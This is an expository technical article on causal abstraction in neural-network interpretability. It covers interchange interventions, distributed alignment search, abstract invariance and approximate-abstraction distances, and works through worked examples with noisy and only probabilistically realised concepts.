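# Causal abstraction when concepts are only probabilistically realised in neural activations

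## Causal abstraction, interchange interventions and the meaning of probabilistic realisation

Causal abstraction is a mathematical theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more complicated one. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out which algorithms run inside neural networks, use it to test claims such as "this network first checks whether two objects match and then uses the result". The complicated, low-level model is the network itself, with its activations as variables. The simple, high-level model has a few variables that a person can name. In its standard form, the theory requires every activation pattern to have exactly one value of each named concept, and patterns with the same value to have the same effects. Trained networks rarely meet these conditions exactly. It is hard to say what a causal abstraction still means, and what evidence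 could support it, when activations are linked to concepts only probabilistically.

Causal abstraction grew out of a problem with aggregate variables such as total cholesterol. Experiments that raised total cholesterol through diet reached opposite conclusions about heart disease, because the total combines one kind of cholesterol that harms and another that protects. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) used this example in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* and defined an "exact transformation" between causal models, which rules out such aggregates. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, found the definition too permissive and tightened it in stages, ending with constructive abstraction, where each high-level variable has its own separate group of low-level variables. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) extended the theory to models that fit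 only roughly. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) applied constructive abstraction to neural networks in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, showed how to learn the alignment between a network and a high-level causal model by gradient descent. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) put the theory and a wide range of interpretability methods into one formalism.

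### Causal models, and a network as one of them

A causal model consists of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that determines the variable's value from the values of other variables. An intervention replaces a mechanism. A hard intervention replaces it with a constant, while a soft intervention replaces it with a new function or distribution, so the variable may still depend on its causes. In an example from the 2025 paper by Geiger and colleagues, X is a digit and Y is True when X exceeds 5. Setting Y to True regardless of X is a hard intervention, and making Y True when X is at most 5 is a soft one.

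A neural network literally meets this definition. Its variables are the inputs, the activations of its neurons and the outputs. The mechanism of a neuron is the arithmetic that computes its activation from the previous layer, and a forward pass, one run from input to output, solves all the equations. An experimenter intervenes by replacing an activation with a chosen number during the run and letting the later layers compute from it. Unlike with the weather or an economy, an experimenter can read and set every variable in a network exactly, so experiments can refute a claim about its causal structure outright.

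### Alignment and the commuting requirement

An alignment links the two models by sorting the low-level variables into non-overlapping groups, one for each high-level variable and one for the variables that the high-level model ignores. For each high-level variable, it also supplies a function that turns a setting of the matching group into a value of that variable. The groups and functions determine a state map $\tau$, which takes a complete state of the network to a complete state of the high-level model, and an intervention map $\omega$, which takes an intervention on whole groups to the corresponding high-level intervention.

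Beckers and Halpern give an example with voters in place of neurons. Ninety-nine people vote on a proposition after a campaign that can run either of two advertisements. The high-level model replaces the individual votes with the totals of three groups of 33, and the overall count with a variable for who won. Here $\tau$ adds up votes. Fixing all 33 votes in a group corresponds to fixing that group's total. No high-level variable describes a single voter, so fixing one person's vote has no high-level counterpart. A fibre is the set of all low-level patterns with the same high-level value. The fibre for "twenty yes votes in group one" holds about 573 million patterns, and the result does not depend on which of them occurs.

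The high-level model $\mathcal{H}$ is a constructive abstraction of the low-level model $\mathcal{L}$ if, for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers,

$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_i)\big) = \mathrm{Solve}\big(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big).$$

$\mathcal{L}_i$ is the network after the intervention, and Solve returns the values that all variables then take. The left side is the result of intervening on the network, running it and translating the outcome into high-level terms. The right side is the result of translating the intervention first and then running the small model. The two sides must be equal for every intervention, so a single intervention for which they differ is enough to refute the abstraction.

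### One interchange intervention, step by step

The standard test case is hierarchical equality. The input is four objects a, b, c and d, and the correct output is (a==b)==(c==d), which is True if both pairs match or neither does, and False otherwise. The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables, $Y_1$ for whether a equals b and $Y_2$ for whether c equals d, and an output $Z$ for whether $Y_1$ equals $Y_2$.

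Suppose a researcher thinks that some group of neurons carries $Y_2$. To test this, the researcher has to set $Y_2$ inside the network, but nobody knows in advance which activations stand for True. An interchange intervention copies them from another run. The following example uses a pair of inputs from the 2025 paper by Geiger and colleagues.

1. Run the network on the base input (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square). The first pair matches and the second does not, so $Y_1$ is True, $Y_2$ is False and the answer is False.
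2. Run it on the source input (square, pentagon, triangle, triangle) and record the activations of the group aligned with $Y_2$. Here $Y_1$ is False, $Y_2$ is True and the answer is again False.
3. Run the base input once more. When the computation reaches the aligned group, overwrite it with the recorded activations, leave the rest of that layer alone, and let the later layers finish.
4. Make the same swap in the high-level model. $Y_1$ keeps its base value, True. $Y_2$ takes its source value, True. The predicted answer is True.
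5. Compare the network's answer with the prediction.

This pair of inputs makes a good test because both ordinary runs output False. A network fails if its answer does not change or if it only copies the source's answer. To pass, it has to combine one comparison from each run.

The same paper describes a small network with hand-set weights that implements this algorithm. Each of the four positions holds one of three shapes, which gives 81 possible inputs. There are therefore 6,561 base–source pairs for swapping either variable, and 531,441 combinations for swapping both from different sources. The code published with the paper checks that the network and the algorithm agree in every case.

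Even if every interchange intervention succeeds, activation patterns that no input produces remain untested, because the swapped activations always come from real inputs. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, treat what these interventions test as a separate, weaker notion called interchange abstraction, which imposes the constructive condition only on states that the low-level model generates.

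### Interchange intervention accuracy

For a network of any size nobody can run every swap, and some swaps will fail. The usual summary is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of tested interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the high-level model predicts:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \mathbb{E}_{i\sim P}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big[\,\mathrm{out}\,\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{out}\,\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})\,\big]\Big].$$

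$P$ is the distribution from which the experimenter draws the interventions, in practice the base and source inputs. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when the outputs agree and 0 otherwise. If base and source are always the same input, the formula reduces to ordinary agreement between the two models' answers. On a balanced task with two possible answers, guessing scores about 0.5.

IIA is weaker than the commuting requirement in two respects. First, it compares only outputs, whereas the requirement compares complete states. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) objects that IIA is insensitive to the high-level model's variables, mechanisms and causal graph. Second, IIA depends on the pairs tested. *PLOT* (2026) notes that a high score supports the proposed correspondence on those pairs without establishing an exact or constructive abstraction. Some definitions of causal abstraction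 include this restriction. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how a Llama language model reasons about cyclic concepts, for example, defines causal abstraction relative to a stated dataset of input pairs.

### Distributed alignment search

Early work looked for concepts in groups of whole neurons. In their 2023 paper Geiger and colleagues show with a tiny network why that can fail. The network computes "p and q" from inputs coded as 0 and 1, and its two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

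$$h_1 = 0.94\,p - 0.34\,q, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,p + 0.94\,q.$$

The network outputs True when $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8, which gives the right answer on all four inputs. Suppose we align p with $h_1$, then run the network on the base input (p False, q True) with $h_1$ replaced by its value from the source input (both True). The high-level model predicts True, since p is now True and q was already True. In the network, $h_1$ rises from −0.34 to 0.60, but the sum is only 1.54, so the output is False.

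The concept is still present in the hidden vector, whose two coordinates are p and q once the rotation is undone. If we swap the first coordinate in that basis and rotate forward again, the sum is 1.88, so the network outputs True, as predicted.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such a basis automatically. For one concept and one source input it works like this:

1. Choose a layer and a number of dimensions $k$ for the concept. Start from an orthogonal matrix $R$, which acts as a rotation.
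2. Run the network on a base and a source, and take the hidden vectors $h_b$ and $h_s$ at that layer.
3. Rotate both, giving $Rh_b$ and $Rh_s$.
4. Replace the $k$ concept coordinates of $Rh_b$ with those of $Rh_s$.
5. Rotate the mixed vector back with $R^{-1}$ and let the network finish its run.
6. Work out from the high-level model which output the swap should produce, and measure the network's distance from it with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification.
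7. Adjust $R$ by gradient descent to reduce the loss, and repeat with new pairs.

Steps 3 to 5 amount to

$$h_{\text{new}} = R^{-1}\big(P_0 R h_b + P_1 R h_s\big),$$

where $P_1$ keeps the concept's coordinates and $P_0$ keeps the rest. Training changes only $R$; the network and the high-level model stay frozen. Because part of the base's vector survives the swap, each neuron in the layer can still depend on the base input, which makes this a soft intervention.

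Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer network on hierarchical equality, and it answered perfectly on objects absent from its training data. With sixteen neurons per layer, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 at the first layer using eight dimensions for each of the two comparisons, and 0.88 using one dimension for each. The best brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 0.60. They also tested an alternative high-level model that stores the identity of the first object and leaves all comparison to the last step. This model solves the task just as well, but its IIA stayed between 0.49 and 0.55 at every layer. Interchange interventions can therefore distinguish between hypotheses that fit the network's ordinary answers equally well. The figures are probably slightly too high, because they are the best of three runs and were scored on the same pairs used to train the rotation.

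### Three ways to fall short of exact realisation

Exact realisation requires that every activation pattern has one high-level value and that patterns with the same value have the same high-level effects. Realisation is probabilistic when one of these conditions holds only with some probability over a stated set of inputs. The term "probabilistic realisation" covers three different situations.

In the case of overlap, the same activation pattern occurs with different values of the concept. If a late layer of the hierarchical equality network keeps only the final answer, the pattern for "True" arises both when both pairs match and when neither does, so it does not determine $Y_2$. If each object is equally likely to be any of three shapes, $Y_2$ is True for one in five of the inputs that produce the pattern. If the designer balances the data so that each pair matches half the time, independently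 of the other, $Y_2$ is True for half of them. Geiger and colleagues note in 2025 that when two inputs give a group the same activations but different high-level values, no abstraction holds under that alignment. The trained network in the 2023 experiments scored about 0.50 at its third layer. Such a loss of information would produce this score, but a badly trained rotation could too.

Activations for the same high-level value can have different effects even when they do not overlap with the activations for other values. In the conjunction network, $h_1$ is 0.94 or 0.60 when p is True, and 0 or −0.34 when p is False, so p can always be determined from $h_1$. Both 0.94 and 0.60 belong to the fibre of "p is True", but in a run on the base (p False, q True), setting $h_1$ to 0.94 makes the network answer True, while setting it to 0.60 makes it answer False. *Causal Abstraction Inference under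 Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) studies such cases, which violate the abstract invariance condition that values merged into one high-level value must have the same high-level effects. These violations may lower IIA only slightly. Of the sixteen possible base–source pairs for swapping p, only the one worked through earlier fails, so IIA is 15/16, or about 94%, even though the exact definition rejects the alignment.

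Partial coverage means that the high-level model describes the network on some inputs and not on others. Geiger and colleagues measured it directly in 2021. They fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to judge whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another, using sentences dense with quantifiers and negation. The high-level model was a tree that works out the logical relation between matching phrases and combines these relations into a verdict. They sampled 1,000 examples and ran the swap on all one million ordered pairs. Then they joined two examples whenever the swap succeeded in both directions, and searched for the largest set in which every example was joined to every other. On such a set the abstraction holds without exception. For almost every phrase variable, BERT had a set of significant size, while an LSTM, an older kind of network that had failed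 to learn the task, had much smaller ones. The search picks its set after seeing the results, which exaggerates the set's size, and it gives no rule for deciding whether a new sentence belongs.

A single IIA figure does not distinguish these situations. If a high-level model holds perfectly on 95 per cent of inputs and every swap involving one of the others fails, the score is about 0.90 (0.95 squared). A few deviant patterns in a fibre that spans the whole dataset could produce the same score. The difference affects what a researcher does next. Overlap means that the chosen activations lack the information, so the researcher needs to look elsewhere in the network. A within-value difference may disappear with a better basis, as it did in the conjunction network, or with a finer concept. Partial coverage calls for a description of the inputs on which the model works.

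### Where the probability comes from

Two other situations involve probabilities and are easy to confuse with these. In one, a network may contain an activation that encodes a probability about a concept, such as the probability that the subject of a sentence is plural. If an activation of 0.7 always stands for 70 per cent and always has the same effects, it exactly realises a concept whose value is a probability.

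The high-level model may also have random mechanisms, as a weather model does if rain today only raises the chance of rain tomorrow. Lorenz and Tull allow a mechanism to be a Markov kernel, which assigns each input value a probability distribution over output values. But their definition of an exact transformation keeps $\tau$ deterministic, so each low-level state corresponds to exactly one high-level state, even when chance affects which high-level state comes next.

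A forward pass is normally deterministic. Language models produce varied text because a program samples words from the finished output distribution. Geiger and colleagues therefore left probability out of their 2025 theory. In probabilistic realisation, the probability comes from the distribution over inputs and from whatever the alignment leaves out.

The older theory already includes a distribution over inputs. Beckers and Halpern define a probabilistic causal model as a deterministic one plus a probability distribution over contexts, which are the settings of the variables that the model does not explain. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) uses the same construction. For a neural network, the contexts are its inputs.

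This spread of inputs leads to uncertainty about a concept because the alignment leaves something out. In the conjunction network, the alignment of p with $h_1$ ignores q, which affects $h_1$. If q is True in a fraction $r$ of the source inputs where p is True, then moving "p is True" into the base (p False, q True) succeeds with probability $1-r$. Anyone who knows both p and q can predict every outcome with certainty.

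Xia and Bareinboim generalise the idea by treating a high-level quantity as a distribution over the low-level quantities it could stand for. The randomness comes from the information that the abstraction loses. In their example, two cheap insurance plans lead to approved claims with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, so the effect of "a cheap plan" depends on how often each is sold. The probability of approval is 0.74 for a company that sells the better plan four times as often as the other, and 0.26 for a company with the reverse proportions. A hard intervention at the high level thus becomes a soft one at the low level, and it needs an intervention distribution, which assigns a probability to each low-level intervention that could carry it out.

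A claim of probabilistic realisation is therefore incomplete without its distribution. If $r$ is set to zero in the conjunction network by drawing only sources in which q is False, the faulty alignment passes every swap of p with an IIA of 1.00, even though the weights have not changed. Beckers and Halpern gave an extreme example of the same problem. They showed that two unrelated models each count as an exact transformation of the other if each model is allowed only one context and the empty intervention. Their first repair was to require that the relation hold for every distribution over low-level contexts, so that the choice of inputs could not hide a difference.

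## What exact realisation requires and how it fails

The exact definition has four conditions: the state map $\tau$ must be a function, it must be surjective, each concept must have its own group of low-level variables, and all members of a fibre must have the same high-level effects. These conditions cover every activation pattern in the scope of the alignment, so the definition does not depend on how often each input occurs. A network can violate one condition and satisfy the rest.

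### The four conditions

Because $\tau$ is a function, it can't assign two values of the same concept to one activation pattern. Researchers running interchange experiments don't specify $\tau$ in advance. In their 2025 theory, Geiger and colleagues construct it by running both models on the same inputs and assigning each pattern the network produces the value of $Y_2$ that the high-level model computes on that input. This construction is impossible when there is overlap, because inputs with different values of $Y_2$ can then produce the same pattern.

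That leaves the patterns that no input produces. Beckers and Halpern require $\tau$ to give these a value too. Geiger and colleagues allow $\tau$ to be partial, meaning undefined for some patterns, and their hand-set network for hierarchical equality shows why this helps. The network computes the size $A$ of the difference between the first two objects and the size $B$ of the difference between the last two. It reports that one pair matches and the other does not when

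$$|A-B| - (1-\varepsilon)(A+B) > 0,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and any two different shapes differ by 1. The rule then gives the right answer for all four combinations of $A$ and $B$.

Suppose $A$ is set to 200, a value no input produces. If $\tau$ labels this pattern "different", the network is wrong when $B$ is 1, because both pairs then differ but the expression is 199 − 198.99, which is positive. If $\tau$ labels it "equal", the network is wrong when $B$ is 0, because the expression is then 200 − 198. No total map therefore makes the algorithm an exact abstraction of this network, but a partial map that leaves out this pattern does. Geiger and colleagues count the commuting equation as false if it leads to a state where $\tau$ is undefined.

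Surjectivity means that each high-level value has at least one activation pattern that realises it. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) includes it among its minimal requirements. Without it, a researcher could add a third value, "unsure", to $Y_2$ even if no activation pattern realised it, and no experiment on the network could contradict any predictions attached to that value.

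The third condition gives each concept its own variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) imposes it to keep the information about different concepts apart inside the network. If $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ shared a neuron, setting one could change the other. Concepts may still share neurons if they occupy separate coordinates in a rotated basis, as in distributed alignment search. Leaving the remaining neurons unused assumes that they make no difference to the computation, which is an empirical claim. Méloux and colleagues point out that existing measures of abstraction mostly take the choice of relevant variables as given.

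The last condition, that all members of a fibre have the same effects, is the hardest to meet. Beckers and Halpern warned against replacing three variables with their sum if two settings with equal sums lead to different outcomes. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* illustrates the point with the climate pattern El Niño. A summary of wind speeds across the equatorial Pacific counts as a cause of sea temperature only if changing the summary has the same effect whichever detailed wind pattern produces the change.

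### The abstract invariance condition

Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, state this last requirement formally. Let $\tau_i$ be the part of $\tau$ that gives the value of high-level variable $i$. Let $f_i(v,u)$ be the pattern that the low-level mechanisms produce in group $i$ when the variables feeding into it have the values they have in state $v$, and the context is $u$. The abstract invariance condition is

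$$\tau(v)=\tau(v') \;\Longrightarrow\; \tau_i\big(f_i(v,u)\big)=\tau_i\big(f_i(v',u)\big) \quad\text{for every } i \text{ and every } u.$$

If two low-level states have the same high-level description, the patterns that the mechanisms compute from them must also share a high-level description in every context. Those patterns may differ numerically as long as they stay in the same fibre.

Xia and Bareinboim prove that, for a given $\tau$, some high-level model matches all the observational, interventional and counterfactual probabilities of the low-level model if and only if the low-level model, or another with the same probabilities, satisfies this condition. If $\tau$ merges $v$ and $v'$, but in the same context one leads to True and the other to False, the high-level mechanism receives the same input in both cases and can return only one answer, so it is wrong in one of them. When the condition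 holds, a researcher can build the high-level mechanism by applying the low-level mechanism to any member of the fibre and translating the result with $\tau_i$, since every member gives the same translated result.

In most sciences nobody knows the true low-level mechanisms, so nobody can check the condition. Xia and Bareinboim (2025) add that any compression of the data violates the condition if the discarded information matters downstream. A neural network's mechanisms are fully known, but a fibre of real-valued activations usually has infinitely many members, so an experimenter can test only a sample of them.

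### Total cholesterol as a failed merger

The standard example of a violation is total cholesterol. Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, give it hypothetical figures, with LDL as the harmful kind and HDL as the protective one:

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
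| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

Setting total cholesterol to medium makes the probability of heart disease either 0.1 or 0.8, depending on how a doctor does it. In the example, 20 per cent of people have high HDL and, independently, 40 per cent have high LDL, which puts the overall rate of heart disease at about 48 per cent. Setting the total to medium can therefore lower the risk well below average or raise it well above. Among people whose total is already medium, the rate is 61 per cent, which matches neither intervention.

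Spirtes and Scheines call such an intervention ambiguous. They consider three ways to report its effect: give the whole range, put a probability distribution over the underlying settings, or answer "can't tell". A randomised trial instead produces a single figure that depends on the diet or drug it happened to use, and the result doesn't show this dependence. An average IIA can mislead in the same way, because it depends on which source inputs were used. Unlike the doctor, though, an experimenter working on a network can inspect every individual swap.

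In a second version of the example, both ways of reaching a medium total give a 0.3 probability of heart disease, so total cholesterol now has a definite effect on heart disease. But HDL also causes another disease, with probability 0.9 when it is high and 0.2 when it is low, so the effect of total cholesterol on that disease is still ambiguous. Whether a fibre satisfies the condition therefore depends on which effects the high-level model includes. An alignment for "the subject is plural" could satisfy the condition when the high-level model predicts only the next verb and violate it once that model also predicts pronouns.

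The second version also relies on two separate probabilities happening to be equal. Causal inference usually assumes that such coincidences do not occur, and Spirtes and Scheines have to modify that assumption to allow for this one. Neural networks allow more numerical variation. If the high-level output is just True or False, patterns with somewhat different numerical effects can still lead to exactly the same answer.

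Sometimes a different merger solves the problem. Xia and Bareinboim's 2024 paper has a simpler version in which the probability of heart disease is 0.9 when LDL is high and HDL is low, and 0.1 otherwise. Replacing the sum with the difference, LDL minus HDL, satisfies the condition because it merges only "both low" with "both high", which have the same probability. In the table above, all four probabilities are different, so any merger loses information that matters.

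### A network with a noisy concept

A hypothetical network, with figures calculated rather than measured, shows what happens when the link between activation and concept is statistical. A concept $X$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The network has an activation $h = X + n$, where $n$ depends on other features of the input and is normally distributed across inputs with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The network outputs the sign of $h$, while the high-level model outputs $X$.

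The obvious alignment maps a positive $h$ to $+1$ and a negative $h$ to $-1$. It matches $X$ on 84.1 per cent of inputs, which is the probability that $n$ does not flip the sign of $h$. In an interchange intervention, the experimenter replaces the base's $h$ with the source's. The high-level model predicts the source's $X$, and the network outputs the sign of the source's $h$. These agree 84.1 per cent of the time, so IIA is 0.841.

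Any value of $h$ can occur with either value of $X$. Among inputs with $h$ near 0.5, about 73 per cent have $X=+1$, and near 2, about 98 per cent do, but the figure never reaches 100. Exact realisation therefore fails, and reducing the overlap would not change that. If the two means were $+3$ and $-3$, IIA would be 0.9987. At $+5$ and $-5$, only about one swap in 3.5 million would fail, but the abstraction would still not be exact. Geiger and colleagues call exact abstraction an all-or-nothing notion for this reason and also offer a graded definition.

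The score falls further when the network combines noisy concepts. Suppose it has two independent concepts, $X_1$ and $X_2$, each with its own noisy activation, and outputs whether the two signs agree. Its answer is right if both signs match their concepts or if neither does:

$$0.841^2 + 0.159^2 \approx 0.733.$$

This is the network's accuracy without any intervention. Swapping the second activation pairs a sign from the base with a sign from the source, and the same calculation applies, so IIA is also 0.733. The network compares the two signs without error, and the whole shortfall arises earlier, where the activations encode the concepts. The score still looks like poor support for the algorithm "find both values and compare them".

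Testing only inputs that the network answers correctly does not always remove the noise. It raises IIA to 1.00 in the network with one concept, where a correct answer means that $h$ has the right sign, but only to about 0.934 in the comparison network. About 3.4 per cent of the correct answers there come from two wrong signs that cancel out, and a swap separates those signs.

### Three failures with the same score

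The network with one concept can also produce all three forms of probabilistic realisation, depending on where the researcher looks for $X$. Suppose $h$ is the sum of two neurons in the previous layer, one holding $X$ exactly and the other holding $n$.

Aligning $X$ with $h$ gives overlap. The same activation occurs with both values of the concept, so no function from $h$ to $X$ exists.

If the researcher aligns $X$ with the pair of earlier neurons, the overlap disappears, because $X$ can always be read from the first neuron. However, the abstract invariance condition now fails, because patterns in the same fibre can produce different outputs. The patterns $(+1, 0)$ and $(+1, -1.5)$ both mean that $X$ is $+1$, but the network outputs $+1$ for the first and $-1$ for the second. Swapping the pair carries over the source's sum, so IIA is again 0.841.

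The researcher could also align $X$ with the first neuron alone. Each value of $X$ then has a single pattern, so its fibre contains no variation. A swap combines the source's $X$ with the base's $n$. When the base's $n$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, as it does on 68.3 per cent of inputs, the output follows the inserted value of $X$. On the other inputs, $n$ overrides $X$, so the output stays the same and the prediction is right half the time. The overall accuracy is $0.683 + 0.317/2$, which is again 0.841.

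This is partial coverage, and the high-level model is wrong here because the output does not equal $X$ in every context. If we treat $n$ as part of the context, the invariance condition holds and an exact model exists: "the output is $X$ unless $n$ overrides it". If we instead treat $n$ as one of the unused neurons, the mistake was assuming it made no difference.

Two further checks can distinguish these cases. The first tests whether a classifier can recover $X$ perfectly from the aligned activations, which is impossible for $h$ but easy for the pair and for the first neuron. The second tests whether failures depend on the source or the base. If the researcher swaps the pair, a bad source fails in every base, but if the researcher swaps only the first neuron, the base determines whether the model can be relied on. A trained network may have all three problems at once, in which case the checks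 will give less clear results.

### Which mappings can explain a computation

The discussion so far takes the alignment as given, but the result also depends on which alignments a researcher allows. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) discuss this choice in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, as part of the old philosophical question of what it takes for a brain or a machine to implement an algorithm. They answer that the algorithm must be a constructive abstraction of the system after a translation, which is an invertible redescription of the system's variables, such as a rotation.

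The alignment map may be partial, but it must give a value to every pattern that arises from real inputs, whether directly or through interchange interventions. A researcher can therefore leave the map undefined for the pattern with $A = 200$, but cannot remove overlap among real inputs this way. Removing that overlap would require excluding the inputs themselves, which would limit the claim to fewer inputs.

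Geiger, Harding and Icard do not fix the class of admissible translations, and one of their examples shows why the choice matters. A circuit for hierarchical equality stores whether the first pair matches and the final answer, but not whether the second pair matches. A translation can recover the missing variable by comparing the two stored ones, but the interventions then become strange. To set "the first pair matches" to True, the experimenter has to fix one stored variable and also rewrite the mechanism of the other so that it depends only on the second pair. With no restriction on translations, and under mild assumptions about the network, every network implements every algorithm that solves its task and that it is large enough to hold.

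Geiger, Harding and Icard accept a permissive definition of implementation because even a strange mapping gives an experimenter control over the system in principle. They require more of a good explanation, which should also predict behaviour on new inputs. A mapping that has little to do with how the system works is unlikely to do that. Suppose a child can judge whether two shapes and two faces show the same relation. If the child does this by comparing two judgements of sameness, the ability should carry over to arrows pointing up or down. If it does not, the supposed variable stood for sameness only within a limited domain. This distinction between implementation and explanation is sensible, but it means that a perfect fit on the inputs used to find a mapping is only weak evidence that the mapping is a good explanation.

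They also consider a network that an algorithm describes almost perfectly. One pair of different objects puts the network into the state that normally means "same", and it gives the wrong answer. Strictly, the network implements a different algorithm that includes this exception. They suggest that the original algorithm may still explain more, because it is simpler or because the larger system treats the exception as an error to correct. Many philosophers hold that a state can represent something only if it can misrepresent it. But under exact realisation, an activation has the wrong value only when an experimenter sets it to that value.

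The noisy network allows both readings. When $X$ is $+1$ and $h$ is negative, we can say that $h$ misrepresents $X$, or that $h$ correctly represents a slightly different concept, its own sign. Only the second reading fits the exact definition. The first keeps the concept the researcher cared about, but its high-level model is wrong on 15.9 per cent of inputs, and Geiger, Harding and Icard set no limit on how often such a model may be wrong.

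## Measuring distance from an exact abstraction

Exact abstraction is all-or-nothing, but many useful scientific models are only approximately right. For example, no real gas obeys the ideal gas law exactly. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern measure how far a high-level model is from being exact. They define several distances, and a high-level model of a given network can be close to exact by one and far from exact by another.

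### From the worst case to the average

Every version starts with a metric $d$, which says how different two high-level states are. The researcher chooses it, and can give errors in one variable a lot of weight and errors in another none. Write $\mathcal{L}_i(u)$ for the state of the network on input $u$ after intervention $i$, and let $\tau_U$ translate the network's inputs into inputs for the high-level model. The mismatch for one intervention and one input is then

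$$\delta(i,u) = d\Big(\tau\big(\mathcal{L}_i(u)\big),\; \mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big(\tau_U(u)\big)\Big).$$

The simplest distance takes the worst case:

$$d_\tau(\mathcal{L},\mathcal{H}) = \min_{\tau_U}\,\max_{i,\,u}\;\delta(i,u).$$

This is the largest error the high-level model makes on any input after any allowed intervention, given the most favourable translation of inputs. If this error is at most $\alpha$, $\mathcal{H}$ is a $\tau$-$\alpha$ approximate abstraction of $\mathcal{L}$. Setting $\alpha$ to zero gives the definition of exact abstraction.

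Here a freak input counts as much as a common one. If the inputs have probabilities, we can average over them instead:

$$\min_{\tau_U}\,\max_{i}\;\sum_u \Pr(u)\,\delta(i,u).$$

This version averages each intervention's error over the inputs, then selects the intervention with the largest average. It also requires $\tau_U$ to turn the network's input distribution into the high-level model's.

A small average can hide a few serious errors. Someone who worries only about errors of size $\beta$ or more can use

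$$\min_{\tau_U}\,\max_{i}\;\Pr\{u : \delta(i,u)\ge\beta\},$$

which is the probability of such an error under the worst intervention. Suppose the noisy network from the previous section reported the number $h = X + n$ itself, and the high-level model predicted $X$. On ordinary runs the error is the size of $n$. It has no upper limit, its average is 0.80, and it is 2 or more on 4.6 per cent of inputs.

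All three distances still look for the worst low-level intervention, which may be one that nobody would ever perform. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern give the example of setting a room to 70°F. Superheating one corner and freezing the rest could produce the right average temperature, but a heater with a fan almost never does that. They describe such knowledge with an intervention distribution, $\Pr_I(i \mid j)$, the probability that low-level intervention $i$ is what carries out high-level intervention $j$. The distance becomes

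$$\min_{\tau_U}\,\max_{j}\;\sum_u \Pr(u)\sum_i \Pr\nolimits_I(i\mid j)\,\delta(i,u).$$

For each high-level intervention, this measure averages the error over the inputs and over the ways of carrying out the intervention. It then reports the largest of these averages, so it is still a worst case over high-level interventions.

### The noisy network under these distances

In the noisy network, one neuron holds $X$, another holds $n$, and the output is the sign of their sum. Let the distance between two high-level states be 0 if they are identical and 1 otherwise. The distances are then as follows, where the middle column still takes the worst intervention:

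| Aligned with $X$ | Worst case | Average over inputs | Average over inputs and implementations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The neuron holding $X$ | 1 | 0.159 | 0.159 |
| Both neurons | 1 | 1 | 0.159 |

Setting the neuron that holds $X$ to $+1$ fails whenever $n$ is below $-1$. The worst-case error is therefore 1, but the average error is only 0.159, because such inputs make up 15.9 per cent of the total. A researcher who tolerates an error of 0.2 would accept the high-level model if they used the average and reject it if they used the worst case. If $X$ were $+5$ or $-5$ instead, the average would fall to about 0.0000003, while the worst case would still be 1.

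When $X$ is aligned with both neurons, averaging over inputs does not reduce the distance. Setting the pair to $(+1, -1.5)$ makes the network answer $-1$ on every input, because the intervention fixes everything the output depends on. The distance drops to 0.159 only if we also average over the patterns that stand for $+1$, with $n$ distributed as it is in real inputs. The same thing would happen in the first row if the experimenter could set the neuron holding $n$, which that alignment ignores.

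Aligning $X$ with the sum $h$ exposes a gap in the definitions. The formulas minimise over $\tau_U$, so we can relabel the inputs. If we label each input with the sign of its $h$ instead of its true $X$, the high-level model is never wrong and all the distances are zero. Requiring $\tau_U$ to preserve the input distribution does not prevent this, since positive and negative values of $h$ are equally common. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern take the minimum because they think $\tau_U$ plays no major role, but it does for a neural network because the true labels connect the high-level model to the concept. If we fix $\tau_U$ to the true labels, the worst-case distance is 1 and the average is 0.159, as expected.

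Overlap also makes it difficult to use an intervention distribution, which requires each low-level intervention to carry out only one high-level intervention, because a source with $h = 0.5$ may have either value of $X$. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) allows for this ambiguity by defining its error for a Markov kernel instead of a function. Restricting the kernels to deterministic ones recovers the usual search for an approximate abstraction map.

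### Interchange intervention accuracy as an average distance

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) belongs to the same family. Subtracting it from 1 gives the average 0/1 distance between the network's output and the predicted output, over the base–source pairs that the experimenter draws. In practice, experimenters estimate this average from a finite sample of pairs. The base serves as the input $u$, and the source determines both the high-level intervention and the activation pattern that implements it. An experimenter who chooses how to draw sources therefore also chooses an intervention distribution, perhaps without noticing.

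IIA is more lenient than the distance with an intervention distribution, because it also averages over the high-level interventions. Suppose a concept is True in 5 per cent of sources, and setting it to True always fails while setting it to False always works. IIA is 0.95, but the distance is 1, since one of the two possible interventions never works. Reporting IIA separately for each value of the concept would reveal the problem without running more interventions.

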